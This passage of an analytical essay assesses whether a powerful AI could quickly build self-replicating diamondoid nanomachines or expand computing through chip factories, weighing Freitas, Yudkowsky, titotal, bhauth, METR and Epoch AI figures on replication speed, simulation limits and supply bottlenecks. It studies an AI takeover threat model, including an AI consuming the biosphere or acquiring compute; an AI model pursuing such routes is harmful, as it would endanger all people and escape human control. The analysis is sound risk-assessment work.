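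Stopping the machines would take more than detecting them. Finney noticed that the defenders in Freitas's analysis could inspect every plant and animal cell on the planet, while the attackers were less efficient than plants. Yudkowsky, replying on the same mailing list, agreed that the two sides were mismatched. Freitas and Merkle accept in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that countermeasures would take significant effort to develop.

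### Living on air, sunlight and rock

Yudkowsky's replicators would live on air and sunlight, a case Freitas also works out. Air contains so little carbon dioxide that a machine with a radius of one micrometre would need about three and a half hours to collect enough carbon for a copy. It would need between 3 and 15 hours of daylight to collect enough energy, if it turned a tenth of the light it caught into useful power. Algae of a similar size aren't much slower, so the machine would have only a modest advantage over them.

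Smaller machines would copy themselves faster, because they have more surface for their mass, but they would also be more exposed to ultraviolet light, which breaks chemical bonds. Freitas calculates that a replicator able to make dozens of copies before it fails would need a graphite shield taking up 99 per cent of its volume, giving it a radius of at least 275 nanometres. In his reply to Finney, Yudkowsky objected that Freitas assumes a single broken bond is fatal. This assumption is cautious for showing that a machine could work, but not for setting a limit on how fast it could multiply, because tougher machines could have thinner shields.

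A 275-nanometre replicator would copy itself in about 46 minutes. If wind and distance were no obstacle, its descendants would block out the Sun after two days. Wind would take about a month to carry them around the world from one place, but releasing them at 10,000 places would cut this to six hours.

Then, at a total mass of about 370 million tonnes, they would start to shade one another. Since they could catch no more sunlight, they would add mass at a constant rate, and Freitas calculates that they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. But he assumes strong sunlight everywhere at all times. At the more realistic average of 200 watts per square metre, both stages would take nearly three times as long, or about five days and then more than six months.

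Air and living matter are only a tiny part of the planet, and the rest is much harder to use. Most rock has combined with as much oxygen as it can, so it is poor fuel. Its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, but existing nanomachine designs need at least 100,000. Replicators that consumed rock would therefore have to stay on the surface and use sunlight. Freitas imagines them covering all the land and capturing 30 per cent of strong sunlight for eight hours a day. They would convert the top centimetre in about 2.6 years and, at that rate, the top metre in 260 years, however quickly each machine could copy itself.

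Machines could get around the shortage of sunlight by building power plants, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, but they would then run into the heat limit.

### What titotal found in 2023

These calculations assume that the replicators exist. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal investigated how close anyone was to building one. Titotal found that the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" came from Yudkowsky, who first used it on Twitter in 2021, and that it didn't appear in the scientific literature. The literature did contain a good deal about placing carbon on diamond, but every publication titotal found from the Nanofactory Collaboration was theoretical or computational.

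Moriarty's Nottingham group was the only one to test the collaboration's predictions. He told titotal that the group had given up on diamond after ten months, having obtained only a few blurred images. Researchers can often restore a blunted silicon tip by pushing it into the silicon surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back.

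The calculations also showed that if two loaded tools met, their carbon pairs would bond and ruin both tools. A tool could ruin itself by pulling hydrogen off a neighbour. And after a tool had pressed its carbon onto the diamond, withdrawing the tool would take less energy if the carbon came away with it than if the carbon stayed behind. In a later simulation, the tool released its carbon every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

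The essay called the field "fairly dead" and gave a guess of at least another 60 years for molecular nanotechnology at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. It did not claim that physics rules the technology out.

The Ottawa experiments of 2025 and 2026 have made part of this account out of date. Placing a single pair of carbon atoms is no longer too hard, and some of the field's leading researchers were working privately when the field looked dead. The theorists' work was of some use, since the Ottawa tool holds its carbon with germanium, as they had proposed. Keeping each tool capped until it was needed stopped the tools from damaging one another. The 60-year guess assumed too slow a rate of research, but the new experiments don't provide a better forecast.

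Other parts of titotal's critique still hold. The Ottawa team has not published any placement of carbon on diamond, and its tool's failures on bare silicon were much like those titotal feared. Nobody has made a machine part this way, let alone a machine that can obtain its own materials and energy.

### Whether a machine could beat a cell

The blogger bhauth made a broader objection, also in 2023, arguing against each of the advantages that people claim microscopic machines would have over living cells. The objection is to the idea of machines that would outperform cells by working in a fundamentally different way.

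The first problem is scarce elements. Algae and bacteria often run short of iron, although they need only traces of it, so a machine made mostly of metal would hardly be able to multiply in the wild. Freitas found that a shortage of sulphur could also slow replication. Published designs for nanomachine parts contain up to 8 per cent sulphur, compared with 0.2 per cent in living matter, so machines that consume living matter might take up to 41 times longer to copy themselves because they would have to collect enough sulphur. A machine made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen would avoid these shortages. But the best-studied tools for placing carbon contain germanium, which a machine that takes its materials from air would have to collect from dust.

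Next, bhauth argues that a replicator needs water inside it. In a dry interior, small parts would stick together. In a vacuum, gas would leak in whenever the machine took in material, and pumping it out would use too much energy. Drexler's selective receptors and hydrogen-covered parts are meant to solve these problems, but nobody has tested them in a working system. Energy use also matters less for a factory with a power supply than for a dust-sized replicator competing with algae for sunlight.

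Diamond raises two further difficulties. A replicator with a diamond shell couldn't grow and divide as a cell does, because there is no gentle way to remove carbon atoms from finished diamond. It might avoid this problem by building its copy in a separate sealed workspace. The more serious difficulty is that building diamond near room temperature requires highly reactive molecules, which would destroy any enzyme-like catalyst used to make them. The tools in Freitas and Merkle's calculations recharge from simple gases such as acetylene, but a free-living machine would have to make those gases itself from air and water.

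The argument against positional assembly goes like this:

1. An arm that places molecules needs a supply of energy and reactive ingredients.
2. Making these requires catalysts that pick out particular molecules.
3. Such catalysts must change shape to grip a molecule and to drive difficult reactions.
4. Anything that flexible flops about at room temperature, so mounting it on a rigid arm gains nothing.
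5. The machine therefore needs enzymes, and ribosomes to make them, and the arms become a redundant extra.

The Ottawa experiments weaken the later steps of the argument. A small cage of atoms, unlike any enzyme, placed carbon where the researchers wanted it, so the tool doesn't have to be a floppy protein. Some small catalysts also work without changing shape much, though they are generally less active than enzymes. But the Ottawa team worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin and used tool molecules made by ordinary chemistry. A free-living machine would still have to turn air and water into usable ingredients, and only cells have been shown to do that in so small a space. The machine might need a wet system to make the ingredients and a dry one to build with them, and every copy would have to include both.

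### Evolution's limits and life as a precedent

bhauth often reasons that if a feature were useful, some organism would already have it. Yudkowsky, like Drexler in 1981, replies that evolution can only take small steps. Each step also has to be useful on its own, and a wheel is no use without a bearing, or a bearing without a wheel. He knew of only three cases in which evolution had produced a freely rotating wheel. One is the flagellum, the spinning tail that bacteria use to swim. Another is an enzyme that makes ATP, the cell's fuel. Wheels are evidently useful, so their rarity suggests that evolution has missed other good designs.

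But a design that evolution missed wouldn't necessarily copy itself faster than a cell. For example, no known organism is built from mirror images of natural molecules, though scientists take the possibility of such mirror-image life seriously. As bhauth points out, it would be no more efficient than ordinary life.

Yudkowsky also argues that flesh is weaker than diamond because a material is only as strong as its weakest links, which in flesh are the attractions that keep proteins folded. In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, bhauth replies that there are several kinds of strength, and that some protein materials withstand impact better than a large diamond. Neither point is very relevant to speed. A replicator needs parts that can release what they hold, and weak bonds are useful for that.

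Existing life is a stronger argument for Yudkowsky's side, although algae fall well short of doubling every hour. An AI could try to redesign microbes instead of starting from nothing, which would avoid many of bhauth's objections. But the microbes would still face the usual limits on cell growth, and something else would have to make the computers.

As one reader of bhauth's post suggested, wet machines could do the multiplying while dry ones make the products that biology can't. Dry machines, like chip plants, would then not have to reproduce faster than bacteria to be worth building.

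Yudkowsky's defenders reply more generally that diamondoid bacteria are only an example, and that a powerful AI would choose whatever method worked. Readers of titotal's essay debated this using the analogy of someone who predicts that a saboteur will sink a ship by blowing up its boilers. If the boilers turn out to be safe, the saboteur may still sink the ship another way. But if blowing them up was the clearest example anyone could offer, the prediction that the ship will sink deserves at least a little less confidence.

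The most obvious alternative for making computers is the enclosed nanofactory. It wouldn't have to digest leaves, withstand ultraviolet light or get its carbon from traces of carbon dioxide, so most of the objections to free-living replicators don't apply to it. At a large enough scale, though, it would face the same limit on heat.

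## How far AI could shorten the development

An enclosed nanofactory would avoid most of the difficulties of operating outdoors, but someone would still have to invent it. Moriarty estimated that it would take 30 years to be able to build small objects atom by atom, and titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60. Both assumed that people would do the research at their usual pace. AI could make development much faster than they forecast, but how much faster depends on which parts of the research take the most time.

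Developing molecular manufacturing involves designing tools and parts, simulating them, making the tool molecules, testing them under a microscope, and getting finished parts to run together as a machine. AI already helps a great deal with design, most obviously for proteins, but the field has plenty of designs. Freitas and Merkle had worked out 65 reaction sequences by 2008, and experimenters have tried very few of them. More designs would help only if someone could tell which ones were good.

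### Why accurate simulation costs so much

Simulation is the cheapest way to sort designs, and in principle quantum mechanics gives the right answer. But electrons repel one another, so the behaviour of each depends on where all the others are. An exact calculation must include every way of distributing the electrons among the available orbitals (the states they can occupy). There are about 240 million ways for ten electrons and 20 orbitals, and about 7 × 10¹⁷, three billion times as many, for 20 electrons and 40 orbitals. A single carbon atom has six electrons, so exact calculations are limited to very small molecules.

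Chemists therefore use approximations. Most of the calculated tools were studied with density functional theory, whose computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms. Coupled-cluster theory, the usual standard of accuracy, accounts for how electrons avoid one another in groups of two and three, and its computing time grows as the seventh power of the number of atoms. The times in the table are based on the assumption that either calculation takes an hour for 20 atoms. The last column is for a diamond surface of the size used in the 2006 simulations.

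| Method | 20 atoms | 40 atoms | 200 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density functional theory | 1 hour | 8 hours | 6 weeks |
| Coupled cluster | 1 hour | 5 days | 1,100 years |

For ordinary molecules, shortcuts that neglect the interactions between distant electrons greatly reduce the figures in the second row. A designer who can't use them has to accept the errors of the faster method, which often gets the height of an energy barrier wrong by about 0.03 attojoules. Because reaction rates depend exponentially on the barrier, an error of that size would make the calculated rate wrong by a factor of about 1,400 at room temperature and about 600 billion at 80 kelvin. Freitas and Merkle rely on cold to suppress unwanted reactions, but cold also magnifies errors in predicting which reactions those are.

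Mechanosynthesis is especially hard to simulate. The usual methods assume that one arrangement of the electrons matters much more than the others, which is true of most stable molecules. They become unreliable when a bond is half broken, because several arrangements can then have nearly the same energy. Every step that pulls a carbon pair off a tool passes through a state like this. Methods that treat all of these arrangements properly bring back much of the exponential growth in computing time. In the Ottawa tool, the calculated strengths of the two competing bonds differ by about one per cent, or roughly 0.005 attojoules, which is less than the 0.007 attojoule error that chemists usually call excellent.

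### Learned models of atomic forces

The biggest recent change is that neural networks can learn to approximate the quantum calculation. Researchers run density functional theory on many arrangements of atoms, then train a network to predict the force on each atom from the positions of its neighbours. Distant atoms have little effect, so the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. Open Molecules 2025, a public collection of training data, has more than 100 million calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. For ordinary molecules, the best models now give results very close to those of density functional theory and run thousands of times faster.

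Speed matters because a simulation advances in steps of about a femtosecond, so following a reaction for one nanosecond takes a million steps. At a minute per step, density functional theory would take nearly two years. A learned model that took a hundredth of a second per step would take less than three hours, and 10,000 processors could run a million such simulations in 12 days. Designers could then look directly for failures that occur once in a million reactions, which was impractical in 2006.

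But a model trained on density functional theory reproduces that theory's errors. Many training sets also consist largely of relaxed molecules and crystals, and models trained on them tend to underestimate how steeply the energy rises in other arrangements, so they predict energy barriers that are too low. The models have the least data on strained, half-broken bonds, and those data are also the least reliable. Adding calculations of such bonds would help with the shortage, but correcting the underlying errors requires either measurements or much more computationally demanding calculations on small clusters of atoms.

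AlphaFold's success with proteins is a poor guide here, because it learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had already measured. The yields from Ottawa come from about 760 trials, which are valuable but cover only a handful of reactions on one material.

### Making the tools and running the microscope

Each new tool is a new molecule for chemists to make. Software can propose a route in minutes, and robots can carry out some of the steps, but the reactions still take hours and somebody has to purify the products. A tool that needed ten steps of two days each would take 20 days to make, even if designing it took no time. But this stage gains a lot from parallel work, because a laboratory could make 50 candidates side by side.

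Automation also moves the bottleneck to the hardware. *New embodied AI system realizes first AI-created graphene and graphene FET* (Peleg, 2026) describes a laboratory in which AI makes graphene and builds transistors from it. The main limit on its output is the time needed to move things, focus the optics and let temperatures settle.

Placing molecules with a probe microscope is slow work for people. Pranger, Ramsauer and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Molecular Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Constraint Solving*, note that experts spend months building such structures by hand. The Oak Ridge system takes over much of this. Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, used it to push carbon monoxide molecules around on copper at 9.7 kelvin, in a repeated loop:

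1. The STM takes an image, and an image-recognition program finds the molecules.
2. Another program assigns molecules to target sites, keeping the distances short.
3. The AI chooses the voltage, current and speed for the next push.
4. The tip comes down close to a molecule and moves towards the target.
5. A new image shows where the molecule went. The AI scores up to 10 points for bringing it closer and 100 for getting it there.

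The team first trained the AI on the results of pushes at random settings, then let it keep learning during construction. Its largest structure has 37 molecules. According to AZoNano, this took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, each push lasting roughly a minute. That is about 24 attempts and 40 minutes per molecule. Narasimha and colleagues give no overall success rate, and one in 24 would understate it because the system deliberately moves stuck molecules in small nudges.

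People had to step in to repair the tip, according to both the paper and AZoNano's article, even though AZoNano also says the system worked for more than 25 hours without an operator. Sometimes the molecules kept moving the wrong way, probably because the end of the tip had changed. When the team fitted a new tip, it had to collect more data and retrain the AI. The Ottawa microscopes might suit AI control better, because their tools are molecules of known structure and a damaged one can be left behind.

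The task was also much easier than mechanosynthesis. The molecules stayed whole and formed no bonds with one another. In a smaller test structure, the team counted a molecule as placed if it was within 0.3 nanometres of its target, whereas the carbon dimers simulated in 2006 tolerated errors of only 0.03 to 0.1 nanometres. Other groups have gone on to carry out chemical reactions. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues, also from 2026, that used deep learning to run reactions at single chosen bonds of a molecule on gold.

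Even an AI that worked no faster than a person would speed up development, because it could run the microscope around the clock. Someone who works 40 hours a week is there for less than a quarter of that time, so a fully autonomous microscope could do about four times as many experiments.

There is almost no evidence about how much AI could speed up the last kind of work, getting parts to run together, because nobody has made the parts. Simulations can show whether a stiff bearing turns, fairly reliably if no bonds break. They are less likely to show what happens when a slightly faulty block from one mill reaches the next, which engineers usually learn by running the machine.

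### What AI can do in research so far

The best evidence on AI as a researcher comes from software. METR measures how long tasks would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length was up to 27 hours for tasks with checkable answers and was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster using an AI model. People with a newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with an older one achieved in eight.

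AI development as a whole has sped up too. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

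AI does worse at tasks where success is harder to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that the agents failed three-quarters of the time at complex code for running finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, partly because they relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings.

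METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, though the newest models came close to an acceptable standard and models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, likewise cautions that the recent speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

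Laboratory work requires deciding which experiment to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this ability in AI agents, using 20 decisions from real biology and drug-discovery records. It gave the agents the evidence available at the time and compared their choices with what the laboratory did. The two best agents met about 41 per cent of the criteria. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first, and the best agent scored 9 per cent on designing experiments.

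These scores may improve quickly. In all five cases where Reilly and colleagues added one sentence pointing to evidence that an agent already had, the agent reversed its wrong decision. It evidently had the knowledge but hadn't used it. Their company sells this kind of training data, so it has an interest in showing a gap. The tasks also involve cells and drugs rather than mechanosynthesis, but a benchmark for mechanosynthesis would hardly be easier, since there is much less published work to learn from.

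Software and mathematics also suit AI training because a computer can check millions of attempts quickly. A single microscope making one attempt a minute would need nearly two years for a million, and the result may be unclear, as it was for the four-carbon chain in Ottawa. So an AI's skill in software carries over directly to controlling instruments, analysing images and running simulations, but much less directly to working out why a reaction failed.

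### Whether a better designer could skip the experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do. A designer can choose reactions with energy differences so large that every reasonable calculation gives the same answer, so it doesn't have to predict every reaction. This worked for the Ottawa team, whose redesigned tool for bare silicon never failed in its trials. Drexler made a similar argument about proteins in 1981, when he wrote that engineers needed only some that fold predictably.

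Where calculations disagree, an AI designer can prepare for each possibility and choose experiments that distinguish between them. If each test ruled out half of the remaining theories, ten tests would be enough to identify the right one among 1,024. The AI could also run many tests at once. Nobody has tried to develop mechanosynthesis this efficiently, so the number of experiments people have needed is weak evidence of how many an AI would need.

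The opposing view is that thinking can't settle a question that the existing evidence doesn't address. Many models of a reaction may fit every published measurement and still give different predictions for one that nobody has tried. Some of the published measurements will also be wrong or misread, like the bright lines that the Nottingham group first took for hydrogen bonds. The ten clever tests work only if the right theory is on the list and the results are clear. A designer who had seen an accident like the broken tool in Ottawa could allow for it, but would have trouble listing every such accident beforehand.

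Some experiments also have to wait for others. Nobody can test how a second layer of diamond grows until the first exists, or how a gear wears until someone has made one. Someone must also build the instruments. Experience with AI research is only partly reassuring about these delays. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing for experiments would hold back progress, though a shortage could still appear later. But an AI researcher can start another experiment by copying a program onto an idle computer, while a chemist needs another microscope to do the same.

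The claim that a superintelligence would need no experiments looks wrong, or at least unsupported. Calculation failed to predict the yields of some of the simplest reactions, and a complete factory would need hundreds of reactions as well as moving parts. It is much more plausible that a very good designer would need a tenth as many experiments as people would. That could turn decades into years, but the remaining time would depend on how quickly the experiments could follow one another.

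### A thousand design cycles

Suppose the work takes 1,000 design cycles, where each cycle means designing something, making it, testing it and deciding what to change. The number is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. If a share s of the cycles must happen one after another, P laboratories can divide up the rest, and the number of successive rounds is

1,000 × (s + (1 − s)/P).

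With 100 laboratories, that is 109 rounds if a tenth of the cycles must be in sequence, and 505 if half must be.

| Length of a cycle | One laboratory | 100 laboratories, half in sequence | 100 laboratories, a tenth in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 19 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| A day | 2.7 years | 17 months | 3.6 months |
| An hour | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 4.5 days |

Adding laboratories soon stops helping much. If a tenth of the 1,000 cycles must run in sequence, even an unlimited number of laboratories would need 100 rounds, only nine fewer than 100 laboratories would. Faster thinking has a similar limit. If two days of a week-long cycle are thinking and five are laboratory work, an AI that thinks instantly makes the whole project only 1.4 times as fast. Choosing better experiments has no such limit. A designer that needed 100 cycles instead of 1,000 would cut every figure in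 the one-laboratory column by a factor of ten. The poor results on choosing experiments therefore matter a great deal, as would a rapid improvement in them.

The bottom row is possible only for some of the work. An hour might be enough to try new settings with tool molecules already under the microscope, but not to synthesise a new molecule, prepare a sample and cool it to 4 kelvin. If 900 of the cycles took an hour and the other 100 took a week, one laboratory would need about two years, and the slow cycles would account for 95 per cent of it. The table also leaves out the time to build the laboratories. If equipping 100 of them took a year, every entry in the last two columns would be at least a year.

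Building a first nanofactory within weeks would therefore require very few slow cycles and equipment that already exists in quantity, and neither condition is met now. Building one in a few years looks possible for an AI much better than today's at choosing experiments, if it had many laboratories and the chemistry held no fundamental surprises. The slow progress in Ottawa doesn't rule this out, because the company there was small and had to invent its methods as it went.

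Even with AI, Drexler favours his staged route, in which protein machines build a second generation of machines, and so on. This route makes better use of AI because models can learn from many measured protein structures, and a laboratory can order DNA for thousands of designs, have cells make the proteins and test them together within a few weeks. But each generation has to work before it can build the next. If five generations each took 20 rounds of two weeks, they would take almost four years in total. The later rounds would probably be slower, because cells can't make the stiff materials that later generations need.

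## Chip factories as the conventional route

Chip factories already turn rock into huge numbers of computers, so an AI trying to get more computation could start by using them. The speed of this route depends on how quickly people can build more factories, the machines inside them and the parts inside those machines.

### From quartz to data centre

The silicon in an AI chip comes from quartz, a common mineral made of silicon and oxygen. A furnace heats the quartz with carbon, which removes the oxygen and leaves silicon that is about 99 per cent pure. Chips need silicon with less than about one foreign atom in a billion, so refiners convert it into a liquid compound, distil the compound and turn it back into solid silicon. They melt the silicon, dip in a seed crystal and slowly pull out a single large crystal. Saws cut this crystal into wafers, discs 300 millimetres across and less than a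 millimetre thick.

A chip plant builds circuits on the wafer in layers. ASML's *Strategic report*, by the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, describes how each layer is made:

1. Deposit a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor.
2. Coat the film with resist, a material that changes when light hits it.
3. Project the pattern for that layer onto the resist.
4. Bake and develop the wafer to fix the pattern.
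5. Use reactive gases to etch away the film where the resist doesn't protect it.
6. On some layers, fire in ions (charged atoms) to change how the silicon conducts.
7. Strip off the remaining resist.

An advanced chip has dozens of layers and takes hundreds of steps to make. ASML says turning a bare wafer into finished chips can take up to six months.

Lithography, the third step on the list, largely determines how small the parts can be. The width of the smallest feature it can print is

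CD = k₁ × λ/NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ covers everything else and is about 0.3 in good practice. The best machines using deep-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, can print features about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which brings the width down to 12 nanometres with standard optics and 7 with the newest "high-NA" optics. Seven nanometres is still about 30 silicon atoms, so light can't print anything like the molecular transistor with 7,694 atoms.

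EUV machines make their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. ASML says its latest machines do this 60,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off mirrors with more than 100 precisely made layers.

Lithography makes up for its coarseness by printing billions of features at once. A wafer with 100 million transistors per square millimetre holds about seven trillion. If an EUV machine handles 220 wafers an hour and each wafer needs 20 passes, the machine completes the EUV steps for about 20 billion transistors a second. The Ottawa microscopes, by comparison, probably take minutes to place two carbon atoms.

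An AI processor also needs memory, which other plants make in much the same way. The fastest type, high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacked memory chips. Advanced packaging then joins the stacks to the processor through wiring that is very fine but still much coarser than a chip's, so it doesn't need EUV machines. Packaging was a major bottleneck for AI processors in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, ASML shipped its first lithography machine for advanced packaging, with up to four times the output of existing equipment. The finished modules go onto circuit boards, then into racks in a data centre with enough power and cooling to run them.

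Chip plants take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI processors, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Its management has said that building there takes at least twice as long as in Taiwan, so much of the delay probably came from permits and a shortage of experienced workers. Once the building is ready, each EUV machine takes another four to six months to install and test, according to the website Live in the Future.

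### Machines that a chip plant can't make

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard ones in 2026. It planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent for 2027 and was considering another 30 per cent for 2028, which would bring it to about 85 and then 110 machines a year. By October even that looked too low to meet demand, and Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that some customers had begun asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. An analyst quoted in LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* estimated that TSMC would get 38 machines in 2027 but wanted about 45.

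ASML can't simply assemble more machines, because it depends on Zeiss for the optics. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* explains that Zeiss can build them at only two sites, both in Germany. High-NA optics contain more than 40,000 parts. Zeiss spends months machining each mirror and needs a vacuum chamber with over 100,000 parts to check the mirrors. It broke ground on an expansion in 2022 and moved into the first new building four years later. ASML had lent Zeiss €1.91 billion by the end of 2025, so a lack of money is probably not the main problem.

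If deliveries of EUV machines rose by 30 per cent a year, the total number in use would grow more slowly than that. If about 300 were in service at the end of 2025, adding 65, 85 and 110 over the next three years would bring the total to 560 by the end of 2028, which means doubling about every 3.3 years. Faster machines also add capacity. ASML's current standard model handles 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for an earlier one, and some installed machines can be upgraded to the same speed. Upgrading every machine in this way would add more capacity than a year of new deliveries, but the gain would come only once.

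Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029, according to Lightsource's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*. His forecast is plausible, though it assumes that memory and electricity stop being tighter limits by then.

A chip plant differs from the proposed nanofactory mainly in its supply chain. The nanofactory would make all its own machinery, while a chip plant makes none of its own lithography machines, which ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers to build. The plant's closure is therefore close to zero, however many processors it makes. Robots that could build chip plants and their machines would raise the closure of industry as a whole, but that would require automating the suppliers too.

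### The memory shortage of 2026

Demand for AI is growing faster than the capacity of the factories that make memory chips. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) covers the December forecast from the market research firm IDC. Supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available capacity for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and NAND, which stores data when the power is off. The table shows the effect on phones, with forecasts for 2026 and 2027.

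| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| Average price | $455 | $585 | $682 |

IDC also expects shipments of personal computers to fall by 14 per cent in 2026 and another 11 per cent in 2027.

Memory makers responded by giving AI a larger share of their existing capacity. *AI's Hunger For Memory Chips Could Shrink Smartphone and PC Sales* describes how the three largest used their limited factory space for high-bandwidth memory, leaving less for phones and laptops. IDC expected DRAM supply to grow by only 16 per cent in 2026. It feared a "potentially permanent, strategic reallocation" of the world's wafer capacity, as quoted in Thurrott's *IDC Says Global Memory Shortage Could Tank PC and Smartphone Sales*.

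By a rough calculation, the fall in annual phone shipments between 2025 and 2027 could free enough wafers to make the memory for about three million of Nvidia's B300 processors a year. This assumes that each of the 314 million phones no longer shipped would have had eight gigabytes. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which uses about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. Taking the memory from every remaining phone as well would supply only about nine million more processors a year. After that, AI companies would need new memory plants or would have to outbid another group of buyers.

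IDC has become more pessimistic about the memory shortage over the past year. Its *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) said the effects could persist well into 2027. In February, IDC (2026) forecast that phone shipments would grow by 1.9 per cent in 2027, but it now expects them to fall by 12.6 per cent, with no relief until the second half of 2028.

Memory makers are even more pessimistic. Micron expects the shortage to worsen through 2028 (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*), and the chief executive of SK Hynix expects it to last until 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). He said so on the day his company's shares began trading on Nasdaq, and memory makers benefit when buyers expect scarcity. The research firm TrendForce is more optimistic and expects prices to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028 (Morales,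 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). The shortage was already severe in late 2025, so even on that forecast supply would take more than two years to catch up with demand.

### How fast AI computing is growing

The world's stock of AI chips is growing much faster than the chip industry. Epoch AI measures this stock in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip with Nvidia's H100 processor. The total passed 15 million in data published in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put it at about 20 million in May.

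According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 aren't statistically significant. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate.

Growth in AI computing is the product of improvements in the chips, growth in the number of wafers, and growth in AI's share of those wafers. Only growth in the number of wafers makes the industry larger. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter's summary of an earlier Epoch AI study, reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the number of chips in them grew by a factor of 1.6. Better chips provided the remaining factor of about 1.6, so they appear to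 account for about half the growth, though leading supercomputers may not be typical of the world's stock.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity added each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Chips in leading AI supercomputers | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| EUV machines made per year (planned) | 1.3 times | 2.6 years |
| DRAM supply (IDC's forecast for 2026) | 1.16 times | 4.7 years |

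Suppose the number of advanced wafers grows by a factor of 1.3 a year, in line with ASML's plans. For the number of AI chips to grow by a factor of 1.6 a year, AI's share of the wafers would have to rise by a factor of about 1.23 each year. If AI started with a third of the wafers, it would be using all of them in a little over five years. After that, AI computing could only double each year, even if chips kept improving at the same rate. If chips stopped improving, AI computing would take 2.6 years to double.

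The largest AI companies can grow faster for a while by taking computing power from others. Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers don't yet use most of the world's AI chips and expects Anthropic and OpenAI to increase their share rapidly over the next few years. It thinks continued growth after that would require "an economic transformation".

### Electricity and money

The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. It cost $35 billion and has a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. At the same ratio of power to computing, 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 31 gigawatts, which fits the estimate of "tens of gigawatts" in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

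That is less than one per cent of the world's electricity, which averages about 3,500 gigawatts. But if the number of AI chips doubled every 18 months and power use per chip stayed the same, they would need all of today's supply in about ten years. More efficient chips would need less power for the same computing, but newer processors often draw more power each. Utilities also have to build power stations and transmission lines where the data centres are, so a local shortage can delay a project even when there is enough electricity worldwide.

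Money is becoming a limit too. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies can borrow to keep expanding, but lenders will want evidence that the computers earn enough to repay the loans.

### What AI could speed up

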